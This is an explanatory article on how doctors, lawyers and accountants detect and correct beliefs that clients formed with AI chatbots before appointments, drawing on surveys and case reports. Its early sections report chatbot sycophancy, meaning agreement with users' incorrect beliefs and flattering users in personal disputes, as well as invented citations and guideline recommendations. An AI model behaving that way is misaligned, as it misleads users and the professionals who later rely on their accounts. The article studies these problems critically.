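# How Professionals Detect and Correct Beliefs That Clients Formed with a Chatbot Before an Appointment

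## What is a chatbot-shaped belief, and how does it reach an appointment?

A chatbot-shaped belief is a belief whose content or strength comes at least partly from a conversation with an AI chatbot. It may be true or false. People now ask programs such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek about a symptom, a legal dispute, a tax bill or an essay, and some of them then see a doctor, therapist, lawyer, accountant, teacher or librarian about the same matter. These clients arrive with an explanation of the problem and often a plan for dealing with it. *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* (Jeffries, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are adapting to patients who bring AI-informed diagnoses and questions.

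Some of these beliefs save everyone time, and the professional can build on them, but others are wrong in ways that are hard to see. Professionals can tell them apart more easily if they know roughly how a chatbot produces an answer and what happens to that answer before the appointment.

### What a chatbot does

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned the statistical patterns of language from a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. It generates a reply piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. Many chatbots can also search the web or read documents that the user uploads, but a fluent reply can still be wrong.

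A hallucination is invented content that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and a year, and none had either right. The researchers trace such errors to two causes. The first is that some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers calculate that the model will invent at least a fifth of birthdays after its initial training. The second is that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, because most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Many details that professionals depend on, such as the name of a court case or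 the wording of a guideline, also cannot be deduced from other facts.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Warmth alone does not count. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply moves towards it; and the move compromises independent judgement or omits a correction that was due. A model should still revise its answer when a patient mentions a new symptom. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the model fails when it gives a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a short statement of opinion ("I believe the answer is X") led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7%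 of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

### From the question to the appointment

A client types a question but leaves some things out, and the chatbot answers. The client forms a belief from the answer, may act on it, and then sees the professional. Something can go wrong at each step, and researchers have studied several of the steps in detail in medicine.

The wording of a user's question can influence the chatbot's answer. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied about 11,000 English-language health conversations from public collections of chatbot logs. The average message was 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 55% of the conversations had only one turn. About 23% of the messages about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition rather than which drug would work best.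 Such questions invite sycophancy. Many are harmless because the drug is suitable, but two clinicians who each reviewed 75 leading questions agreed that 18 asked about an inappropriate treatment.

People also omit things, often because they do not know what is relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and had most of them consult a chatbot about what was wrong and where to seek care. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. These participants had a full written description of the case, whereas a real patient has to notice and select the details unaided. Doctors make up for this by asking questions,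 and chatbots can too. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a set of four studies by Google researchers, participants valued a chatbot that first asked for missing details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

The experiment by Bean and colleagues also shows that participants identified relevant conditions less often than the models did. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases. In conversation with participants, the models named one in 66% to 73% of cases, and the participants' final answers included one in fewer than 35%. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation on average, but only a third of these were correct, and participants were not good at choosing among them. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".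 A professional who hears "the chatbot said so" is therefore hearing what the client took from the chatbot's answer, which may be less accurate than the answer itself.

The experiment dates from the autumn of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) still rates doctors as better at weighing treatment options. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a dedicated space for medical records in ChatGPT. This may supply some of what users leave out, but not symptoms that nobody has written down or the results of examinations that haven't been done yet.

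Sometimes a person acts on a chatbot's answer before seeing a professional. *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* ("Patients bring an AI diagnosis into the consulting room: why does the doctor sigh first?"; 吕, 林 and 陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department in Henan province. Two weeks earlier he had felt tired, lost his appetite and noticed dark urine. He typed the symptoms into an AI program and bought medicine based on its answer. By the time he reached the hospital, his liver enzymes were more than ten times the upper limit of normal. The doctor believed the medicine carried a risk of liver damage. The symptoms came before the medicine, so it cannot explain the whole illness, but the man went two weeks without seeing a doctor and had to be admitted.

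The appointment may also come very late. Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that harmful advice from ChatGPT led to a serious health crisis. No court finding supports the allegation so far, but by his account, no professional could have corrected his belief in time.

### Five kinds of belief

What a professional should do about a chatbot-shaped belief depends on what, if anything, is wrong with it.

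Some beliefs formed with a chatbot are true and useful. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hugo Campos, a patient advocate, used chatbots when his father had a severe itchy rash and faced a wait of months for a dermatologist. Campos gave several chatbots his father's medical notes, blood results and photographs, and they suggested a possible link with his father's chronic kidney disease. He checked the suggestions online and by email with medical professionals, then changed his father's diet and skin care and applied a steroid cream. The rash improved markedly within ten days. A single case cannot show that the kidney link explained the improvement, since moisturiser and steroid cream relieve many rashes, but the family could now tell the dermatologist about a possible cause and how the rash had responded to treatment.

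Other beliefs are true in general but wrong for the particular client. A family reads that surgeons should remove at least 30 lymph nodes in stomach cancer, and demands this for a relative whose tumour may not require that many.

A belief can also be plainly false. 吕 and colleagues report on a patient with a back injury who consulted DeepSeek, concluded that it was an acute strain of the lower back muscles, and decided to lie flat and avoid movement. A rehabilitation doctor in Beijing examined the patient and instead found a joint problem in the legs. The patient improved clearly after treatment for it.

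Other beliefs rest on an invented source. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* tested three chatbots on questions about bruised lungs and found that some answers referred to guideline recommendations that do not exist. A patient who quotes such a recommendation seems better informed than one who quotes nothing, and the doctor may spend time looking for it.

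Finally, a client, such as one seeing a therapist or divorce lawyer, may have already held the belief and become more certain of it after talking to the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were somewhat less willing to make amends. Because the study compared two chatbots, part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic one making people less sure they were right.

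A belief can belong to more than one of these kinds. Professionals have to check a claim separately from its source, because a claim with an invented reference may still be correct, and a conviction that a chatbot strengthened may have been right from the start.

### The demand for thirty lymph nodes

The family's lymph-node demand was based on something real. Zhu Mansheng, a gastrointestinal surgeon at a hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, told 吕 and colleagues that a patient's relatives had used AI to look up stomach cancer surgery and, before the operation, insisted that the surgeon remove at least 30 lymph nodes. The cancer tends to spread through these small glands, so surgeons remove the ones around the stomach to take out any cancer that has reached them and to learn how far it has spread.

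The number has a respectable origin in the standard staging manual, which recommends at least 16 nodes and treats 30 as more desirable, according to *Retrieval of 30 Lymph Nodes Is Mandatory* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The paper's own retrospective study of 1,177 patients with stage II cancer found that 86% of those with 30 or more nodes removed were alive five years after surgery, compared with 76% of those with fewer. The difference was significant overall, but the benefit varied by subgroup. It was significant among patients over 60, men, those whose whole stomach was removed and those with the more advanced stage IIB disease. The paper's full title therefore limits the claim to "selected" stage II patients. Without that qualification, the title reads just like the family's demand, though nobody knows whether the chatbot drew on this paper.

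Other research puts the line elsewhere. *The minimum number of examined lymph nodes was 24 for optimal survival*, *The minimum number of examined lymph nodes was 24 for optimal survival*

 puts the best threshold at 24, from records of 12,670 operations in China. Chu and Yang (2015), in *Impact on survival of the number of lymph nodes resected*, studied patients whose nodes contained no cancer. Removing more than 15 nodes went with better survival when the tumour had grown deep into the stomach wall or through it, but not when it was shallower.

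Surgeons plan by region rather than by node count. The Japanese Gastric Cancer Association's *Japanese gastric cancer treatment guidelines 2025 (7th edition)* (2026) recommend removing more node groups when the tumour has reached the muscle of the stomach wall or spread to the nodes seems possible, and fewer in early tumours without signs of spread. The nodes are counted after removal, and in the hospitals that Chen and colleagues studied, surgeons searched the removed tissue for them by sight and touch. The number of nodes there are to find varies with the person and the tumour, according to *Clinicopathological Factors Predisposing to No. 12a Lymph Node Metastasis in Gastric Cancer*, and Zhu notes that some patients with early cancer yield few. No surgeon can promise 30 in advance, and Chen and colleagues warn that trying to harvest more may lead to more complications.

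Some of the ten-point difference may also reflect better staging rather than better surgery. Examining fewer nodes makes it easier to miss cancer that has spread, so a group of patients with low counts will include some whose disease is more advanced than their records show. This makes the group's survival look worse.

The Yicai report does not give the patient's stage, so 30 may have been a sensible hope in this case. The mistake was treating it as a requirement for every tumour. If the surgeon had told the family that the chatbot was wrong, they could have found published studies supporting it within minutes. They needed to know when the finding applies and whether it applied to their relative.

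### Belief, confidence and action

A professional may want to change what the client believes, how sure the client is, or what the client will do. Each can change without the others, and Bean and colleagues measured all three separately. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant, marked their confidence on a sliding scale, and chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Someone can identify the illness correctly and still choose the wrong next step. Even the models, working alone from the full scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but picked the right level of care in only 56.3%.

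Confidence needs separate attention because a client can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which fluent AI explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI's conclusion, whether or not it was correct. A patient who thinks a diagnosis is likely will usually accept a test that could rule it out, but one who is certain may see the test as a waste of time or a sign that the doctor does not know what is wrong.

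Action is sometimes the easiest of the three to change. A hospital doctor in Beijing told 吕 and colleagues that patients often repeat a diagnosis from AI but mostly go along with further tests once they hear that only tests can confirm it. They may keep believing the diagnosis in the meantime, but this does little harm. The family who wanted 30 lymph nodes could likewise have kept their belief that more nodes are often better, as long as they let the surgeon fit the operation to the tumour. The doctors treating the man in Henan had to get him off the medicine first, and could leave his theory about why he felt tired until later.

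## How often do doctors meet patients who have asked a chatbot?

Between a sixth and a third of American adults use AI chatbots for health information, depending on how pollsters ask, and about two-thirds of doctors in surveys from Saudi Arabia and China have met patients who do. These figures can't be used to estimate how many of a doctor's patients consult a chatbot before an appointment, because the public polls include people who never go on to see a doctor, and the surveys of doctors count one who has met a single such patient in six months the same as one who meets them daily.

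### How many people ask

Several American organisations have polled the public on this. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, asked about the past year. Gallup and the non-profit West Health (2026) ran a larger survey, which asked about AI use in only the past 30 days. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) gives a Pew Research Center figure without stating a period, and TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* gives one from a separate Gallup report. In May 2026 KFF switched to asking how often people use each source, and Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports the result.

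| Poll | Dates | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | Sought advice on physical or mental health from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | 7 to 31 May 2026 | Uses AI chatbots for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Gallup and West Health | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
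| Pew | Reported April 2026 | Has used AI chatbots to gather health information | 22% |
| Gallup, separate report | Reported 2026 | Turns to AI chatbots for medical information | 16% |

These figures probably differ largely because the survey questions differ. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash last summer belongs in KFF's 32% but not in a count of the past 30 days, and may not think of themselves as someone who "turns to" chatbots. Use seems to be growing, since KFF found only 17% using chatbots monthly for health in an earlier poll. All these figures may be too low, because search engines now put AI-generated summaries above their results and people read them without choosing to consult an AI.

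Only some of these people reach a doctor afterwards. In KFF's first poll, 29% of adults had asked a chatbot about their physical health, and 58% of those later followed up with a doctor or other provider. So about one adult in six asked a chatbot and then saw a professional within the year. For mental health, the follow-up rate was 42%. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, 21% had asked about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older people.

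Among people who had used AI for health in the past month, 59% sought guidance before an appointment and 56% after one, according to eMarketer's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist*. A patient who asks afterwards may come to doubt what the doctor said, and the doctor won't find out until the next visit, if at all.

Some patients stay away from the doctor because of what AI told them. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, respondents said whether AI advice had stopped them from seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen. Gallup estimates that about 14 million adults skipped a visit. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* describes this as 14% of the people polled, but the 14% must refer to a smaller group, because West Health equates 25% of adults with 66 million people,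 which would make 14% of all adults about 37 million.

吴 (2026), in *身体不适问AI？* ("Feeling unwell? Ask AI?"), reports an online survey of 1,333 people by the newspaper China Youth Daily, in which 92% had asked AI about an illness or sought medical advice from it. Two-thirds of the respondents were born in 1990 or later and under 3% lived in the countryside, so the figure doesn't represent China as a whole. The survey also found that 69.7% take AI advice to their doctors. The Economic Observer's *先问AI再看医生* (2026) ("Ask AI first, then see the doctor") misreported this as nearly seven in ten people who walk into a consulting room. A waiting room contains far more elderly people than an online survey does, and many of them don't use chatbots.

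Patients who have asked a chatbot also don't necessarily believe it. In Gallup's survey, only 4% of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Many of the others presumably arrive with a question rather than a firm belief.

### What doctors report

The most detailed survey of doctors comes from Saudi Arabia. Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 physicians between 1 January and 26 February 2026. In the previous six months, 262 of them (66.7%) had dealt with a patient who used AI tools for health information.

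The researchers then asked those 262 how often patients presented such information. Fifty-five percent chose "sometimes", 23.7% "rarely", and 21.4% "frequently" or "always". Most (79.4%) agreed that they spend more time when a patient brings information from AI, and 65.7% agreed that patients' use of AI makes clinical decisions more challenging. Few disagreed with either statement, although nearly a third were neutral on the second. Three-quarters said they discuss the information with the patient, and 55.3% said they take it into account.

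*信医生，还是信AI?* ("Trust the doctor or trust AI?"; 邹, 朱 and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Fudan University and a Shanghai hospital, gives a rough frequency. It covered 75 doctors, 93% of them from community health centres, and 143 mostly older residents. The doctors reported how often they met patients who had looked up health information with AI: 36% met them two to four times a month, about 11% saw two or three a week, and 24% saw more than four a week. Together these groups are the "seven in ten doctors" that Chinese newspapers have since quoted. Five such patients a week would still be only 5% of consultations for a doctor who holds 100 a week.

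Doctors with older patients may rarely meet people who have asked a chatbot. Two of the Beijing doctors whom 吕 and colleagues interviewed said they seldom see anyone with an AI diagnosis. One of them treats mostly elderly people. The other said that old people generally can't use the tools and that young people tend to bring the AI's answer to discuss.

*Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and six staff who handle patient complaints at large hospitals in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, conducted between April and July 2025. A cardiologist said that going through the evidence with patients who bring recommendations from DeepSeek was "quite exhausting". Explaining why the recommendation did not suit the patient sometimes took longer than discussing the treatment. Another doctor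 had 50 patients to see in a morning, which leaves little time for such explanations.

崔 and 孟 (2026), in *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* ("How consultations are changing in the AI boom"), quote an emergency doctor in Shanghai who sees a new step in every consultation with a patient who has asked a chatbot. According to this doctor, doctors must now explain why their judgement differs from what the patient found, as well as explaining the illness, the tests and the treatment.

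### The benefits doctors name

The same doctors also see benefits. In the Saudi survey, 56.2% of all 393 physicians agreed that AI tools empower patients to make decisions about their health. Fewer (40.5%) agreed that the tools help the relationship between doctor and patient, and 29.2% disagreed. In the Fudan survey, 56% of doctors thought AI helps patients understand their illness, and 41% thought it makes communication more efficient. However, 73% worried that it adds to misunderstanding or anxiety, and 55% that it gives doctors more explaining to do. Since 56% and 73% add up to 129%, at least 29% of the doctors must hold both of those views.

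Their comments show how both can be true. One community doctor told 邹 and colleagues that some patients who had consulted AI described their problem more clearly and asked more about causes and precautions. But the chatbot presented general knowledge so thoroughly that patients mistook it for advice about themselves. In the survey, 81% of the doctors named advice not fitting the individual patient as a main risk, more than named any other risk. Another doctor had patients who became frightened because they read that a problem needed prompt attention, and they then needed longer to calm down.

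Zhu Mansheng, the surgeon who faced the demand for 30 lymph nodes, told 吕 and colleagues that it is good when patients read up on their condition, because the conversation then has a foundation and needs less basic explanation. One of the doctors Shi and colleagues interviewed would rather patients asked AI than relied on the search engine Baidu or their neighbours, since "at least most AI information is accurate". The interviewees distinguished between patients who used a chatbot to learn about their condition and those who used it to challenge the doctor, and the second group wore them out.

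Primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands sounded even calmer. Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 of them between February and June 2025 for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*. Some had met or heard of patients who look up symptoms with a chatbot, and several compared it with Google. A Dutch doctor was "not afraid of it" and tells patients which parts are right and which are wrong. Others expected chatbots to help patients understand scans and doctors' notes, or explain to a doctor why a problem is urgent. They also worried that patients would misread medical information and become anxious, or get an oversimplified answer because they had told the chatbot too little. However, the researchers recruited only doctors who already used large language models at work, and a third of the group had an IT role or special knowledge of IT, so doctors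 who distrust the technology were unlikely to be included.

Patients report benefits too. In Gallup figures reported by FOX 29, 46% said AI had made them more confident when talking to a medical professional, and 22% believed it had helped them spot a problem sooner. 崔 and 孟 describe a man in Wuhan who uploaded his mother's laboratory results while she was in intensive care, hoping only to understand the terms. The AI flagged one value as critical. He then consulted several doctors online, who helped determine what was wrong, and he believes the problem might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

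### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

Averaging the surveys would suggest that about two-thirds of doctors meet these patients, but that figure would mean little because of how respondents were recruited. In the Saudi study, for example, Almalki and AlMubarak sent their questionnaire out through WhatsApp, Telegram, LinkedIn and X and asked doctors to forward it, so nobody knows how many saw it and ignored it. Doctors who had met such patients may have been more willing to answer.

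The overall figure also depends on which doctors were surveyed. The paper's tables show that 80% of doctors in their thirties had met such a patient, compared with 29% of those aged 50 or over. The figure was 82% in internal medicine and related fields and 54% in surgery. Internal medicine supplied 45% of the sample, so a survey of the same hospitals with more surgeons and older doctors would have produced a much lower overall figure. Older doctors may see fewer of these patients, or their patients may be less willing to mention a chatbot to them.

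Asking doctors whether they have met a patient who mentioned a chatbot is also a poor way to estimate how common such patients are. If a share *p* of patients mention a chatbot and a doctor sees *n* patients, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A doctor who sees 2,000 patients in six months has an 86% chance of meeting one even if only one patient in 1,000 mentions a chatbot. At one in 100 the chance is practically 100%, so nearly all such doctors would answer yes whether 1% or 40% of their patients mentioned a chatbot.

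Surveys that ask about frequency have a different problem, because doctors interpret words like "frequently" differently. In March 2026 the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference tools to clinicians, surveyed 355 doctors and nurses. According to eMarketer's *More patients are bringing genAI health advice to the doctor's office*, 60% said patients "frequently" or "very frequently" arrive having used AI, nearly three times the Saudi share for "frequently" or "always". But the Saudi question covered only patients who present the information, while Wolters Kluwer's covered all patients who have used AI. Doctors can only guess how many have used it, since surveys in Poland and by the booking company Zocdoc suggest that many patients don't tell them.

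Asking patients directly avoids this problem. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* (2025) reports a study that enrolled 300 urology patients, 292 of whom completed it. It found that 8% had ever used a language model for a medical question, while 82% had used Google. The 8% figure is out of date and comes from a group with a median age of 64, but it is a share of patients, which is what a clinic needs to know. A better survey would ask every patient in the waiting room whether they had used a chatbot to prepare for that visit.

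### Was the patient wrong, and did the visit take longer?

Almost none of this research shows how often the patients' beliefs were mistaken. The Saudi questionnaire asked doctors whether AI information is reliable in general (20% agreed, 33% disagreed) and whether self-diagnosis with AI poses significant risks (78% agreed). All 393 doctors answered, including the 131 who had met no such patient in the previous six months. Their answers are opinions about the technology and can't be used to count errors. Doctors in the Fudan survey likewise reported their worries. In the interviews, the doctor who disagreed with the chatbot also judged whether it was wrong, and nobody checked the records to see how the case turned out.

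Individual cases can be clearer. 崔 and 孟 report on a three-year-old boy in Zhejiang province with a history of asthma. In August 2026 his mother typed words such as "allergy", "asthma" and "night-time cough" into an AI, and its answer was an acute asthma attack. She refused the chest X-ray that the doctor advised and took home only inhaled medicine. Two days later he was breathing fast, and the hospital found viral pneumonia together with a bacterial infection. The later examination established at least that pneumonia had been missed. But newspapers choose cases because they went badly, and they don't report the ones in which a chatbot correctly identified asthma.

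The evidence on visit length is just as weak. The Saudi doctors who reported longer visits were relying on memory, and they probably remember the difficult ones. The statement they responded to also didn't let them specify how many minutes longer the visits were. Patients who consult a chatbot may also have more complicated problems that would have needed longer visits anyway.

The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* timed consultations and found that patients who first used a chatbot built for the purpose spent an average of 3.14 minutes with the doctor, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who did not, a reduction of 28.7%. Most of the Saudi doctors reported the opposite. The two results need not conflict, because a tool designed to prepare patients for a particular clinic differs from a general chatbot that has already given someone a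 diagnosis at home. In *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, the plan for two further trials, an assistant records when each patient enters and leaves the doctor's office. Any clinic could do the same, and if it also asked patients whether they had consulted a chatbot about the problem, it could compare the length of the two groups' consultations.

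## What do lawyers and accountants see in their clients?

Like doctors, lawyers and accountants say that some clients arrive better prepared, while others are confident in a plan that doesn't fit their case. But by the appointment, the client may already have sent a letter to the other side, filed a tax return or told a chatbot something that an opponent can later obtain. It is unclear how often these clients are wrong, and most of the figures from accountants come from companies that sell them software.

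### Who asks a chatbot about a legal problem

The most useful figures come from *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study by the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 3,287 people through the online panel Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although young people had no more disputes than older ones. The share in the general public may be lower, because members of an online panel probably use chatbots more.

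Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have gone to the charity Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. These percentages imply that about 79 of the roughly 612 people who consulted a solicitor had also used a chatbot, or roughly one in eight. That figure is more relevant to a solicitor than the overall one in six, though it doesn't show whether clients consulted the chatbot or the solicitor first.

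About a third of the users (77) shared conversations with the researchers. They chose which ones to share, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each use is. Many asked about their rights or wanted help with a letter. One person pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

Others used the chatbot to check on their lawyer. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* describes a woman who found it "very unprofessional" that the solicitor handling her property purchase had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Another client asked whether it was "appropriate" for a conveyancer to request their mortgage funds "without my consent". Conveyancers routinely request these funds before a purchase completes, so the answer depends on what the client had agreed to, and the chatbot has only the client's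 account of that. A client who gets a sympathetic answer may come to the next meeting with a complaint.

JUSTICE has not yet studied how good the chatbots' replies were or whether people acted on them. Surveys of lawyers don't answer these questions either. Lawyers Weekly's *Your AI-armed client isn’t the problem. How we respond might be* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that two-thirds of client-facing lawyers have seen AI change how clients behave, but this could mean that clients ask better questions as easily as worse ones.

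### Nine legal grounds, one workable claim

Two law students at the University of Sussex have written about clients of the university's legal clinics. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a woman who came to the housing clinic about a dispute that began in 2022. She had nine legal grounds against her landlord, including late protection of her deposit, missing safety certificates, removed furniture and noise.

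Much of this held up, as the problems were real and she presented them in a logical order. But some of the advice was incomplete, some was "subtly but significantly off", and some led her to expect more than she was likely to get under the law. After the clinic worked through the case, only the deposit claim remained feasible.

The chatbot may have been right about the law on some of the eight grounds that failed, because a landlord can break a rule without the tenant having a claim worth bringing. Bouzekrai doesn't say which grounds failed for that reason and which rested on a mistake about the law, but in either case the client needed someone to tell her which grounds to drop.

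*AI as a Legal Advisor* (Evans, 2026) describes a client, "Sharron", who came to a family law clinic with a sound understanding of her rights in a niche area but a doubtful plan. She wanted to hear how strong her case would be in court, and when the students asked about mediation, she said she had not considered it for this type of problem. Their supervising solicitor said that most solicitors advise settling and treat court as a last resort. Sharron needed to hear about other ways to use her knowledge of the law, rather than have that knowledge corrected.

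Both students seem to have inferred that the client used AI from how the client presented the case, since neither describes the client mentioning it. Sharron could have learned her rights from a website and preferred court from the start. Evans also links AI to a fall in enquiries at the clinic and a shift towards more complex questions. That is plausible if people now take basic questions to a chatbot, but a small clinic's caseload can change for many reasons.

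### What accountants report

Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, commissioned the polling company Censuswide to survey 500 British accountants and bookkeepers in December 2025. Dext's *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2025) reports that half of them knew of a business that had lost money through incorrect or misleading AI advice. About 31% saw client mistakes caused by such advice every week, and only 5% had never seen one. Censuswide surveyed 500 Australian accountants and bookkeepers in May 2026. Dext's *Australian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026) reports that 63% knew of such losses and 44% saw such mistakes every week.

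As in the surveys of doctors, a respondent who knows of a single case can answer yes, and several accountants may have heard of the same business. Dext also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells specialist accounting tools of the kind its spokesman contrasts with general chatbots. The time spent on corrections is uncertain too, because Dext's British headline says that two-fifths of respondents spend four to ten hours a week fixing mistakes, but the text below it says four to ten hours a month.

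Ravical, another software vendor, surveyed 500 senior decision-makers at British accounting firms with 30 or more staff. The survey therefore left out the sole practitioners whom many small businesses use. Ravical's report *Accounting in the age of AI* (2025) states that 64% of businesses use ChatGPT for advice before consulting their accountant. But Ravical asked accountants, not businesses, so the figure can only reflect what accountants believe about their clients. More usefully, 54% of firms said they had needed to correct advice from ChatGPT, and a further 20% said that clients frequently ask them to step in. Ravical also reports that 39% of clients use AI to check or challenge their accountant's advice, and wrongly calls this "more than two thirds".

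A survey for HMRC, the British tax authority, gives an independent comparison, although it isn't about chatbots. Campbell, Earl and colleagues interviewed 1,860 tax agents by telephone in autumn 2025 for *Agents, Small and Mid-Sized Businesses Customer Survey 2025* (2026). Half had encountered errors in their clients' tax dealings in the past year. Thirty-four percent blamed HMRC for the errors, and only 3% blamed their clients. The researchers describe these figures as shares of the agents who had encountered errors, but the figures for all the causes add up to exactly 50%, so they are probably shares of all agents. In that case, about 6% of the agents who had encountered errors blamed their clients.

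This is hard to reconcile with Dext's description of accountants who face clients' AI mistakes every week, but the two surveys may count different things. An accountant who removes a wrong expense claim before filing has corrected a client's mistake, but might not consider it an error in the client's dealings with HMRC. If so, accountants may be catching many chatbot mistakes before they reach a tax return.

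### The errors that recur

One frequent error is applying the law of the wrong place. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Davies (2026), an American defence lawyer, gives the example of a client charged in Kansas who brings a promising ruling from Tennessee. The lawyer then has to read the ruling, check whether the same rule applies in Kansas and compare the facts of the two cases. In *When the client brings ChatGPT to the consultation*, Hatley (2026), who runs a family law firm, describes a version that is harder to spot. If one spouse lives in Virginia and the other in Texas, the chatbot's strategy is likely to mix the rules of both states. Hatley calls such advice "plausible but wrong".

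Chatbots can also apply the wrong country's rules to tax questions. *Using apps, AI and online tax tools safely* (2026), from Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, tells readers to make sure that an answer is based on British rather than American rules. The Australian Taxation Office's *From hacks to half truths* warns that AI may draw on foreign law or outdated sources.

Outdated answers matter most where the law sets a specific figure. In April 2024, Britain raised the turnover at which a business must register for VAT, its sales tax, from £85,000 to £90,000. A chatbot that relied on older text would tell a business with a turnover of £87,000 to register even though it doesn't have to.

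A client who has the right threshold can still compare it with the wrong figure. LITRG describes someone who sells craft goods through a website that keeps a 15% fee. The seller receives £892.50 in the bank, but the income that counts is the £1,050 earned before the fee. That is above the £1,000 trading allowance, under which small amounts of income are tax-free. LITRG gives this example as a warning about bookkeeping apps, but a chatbot given only the bank figure could make the same mistake.

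Misread expenses top both of Dext's lists. The table shows the share of accountants and bookkeepers who reported each error.

| Error | UK, December 2025 | Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted business expenses | 46% | 45% |
| Incorrect VAT (UK) or tax (Australia) claims or charges | 41% | 43% |
| Flawed personal tax planning | 35% | 39% |
| Incorrect business tax planning | 34% | 38% |
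| Payroll errors | 34% | 29% |

Questions about expenses are difficult because the answer depends on how the client used what they bought. If half of an £80 phone bill is for business, the client can claim only £40, but a client who asks a chatbot whether a phone bill is deductible may not mention the private calls. Questions about contracts can also depend on facts the client leaves out. Davies imagines a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot could find the right clause, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay.

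An accountant may also meet clients whose mistaken beliefs came from the government's own chatbot. In May 2026, the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, which helps people find and understand its published guidance. LITRG's tests suggest that the chatbot is useful for pointing people to the right page but that its accuracy is still limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

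### Deadlines, documents and fees

A professional can correct a client's mistaken belief too late to help. HMRC's *Spotting bad tax advice online* reports that chatbots have wrongly suggested that VAT deadlines move when they fall on a weekend or bank holiday. A business that believes this may file an accurate return late. Patients can also lose time, but doctors usually have some choice about when to test or treat them, whereas accountants can't move a legal deadline.

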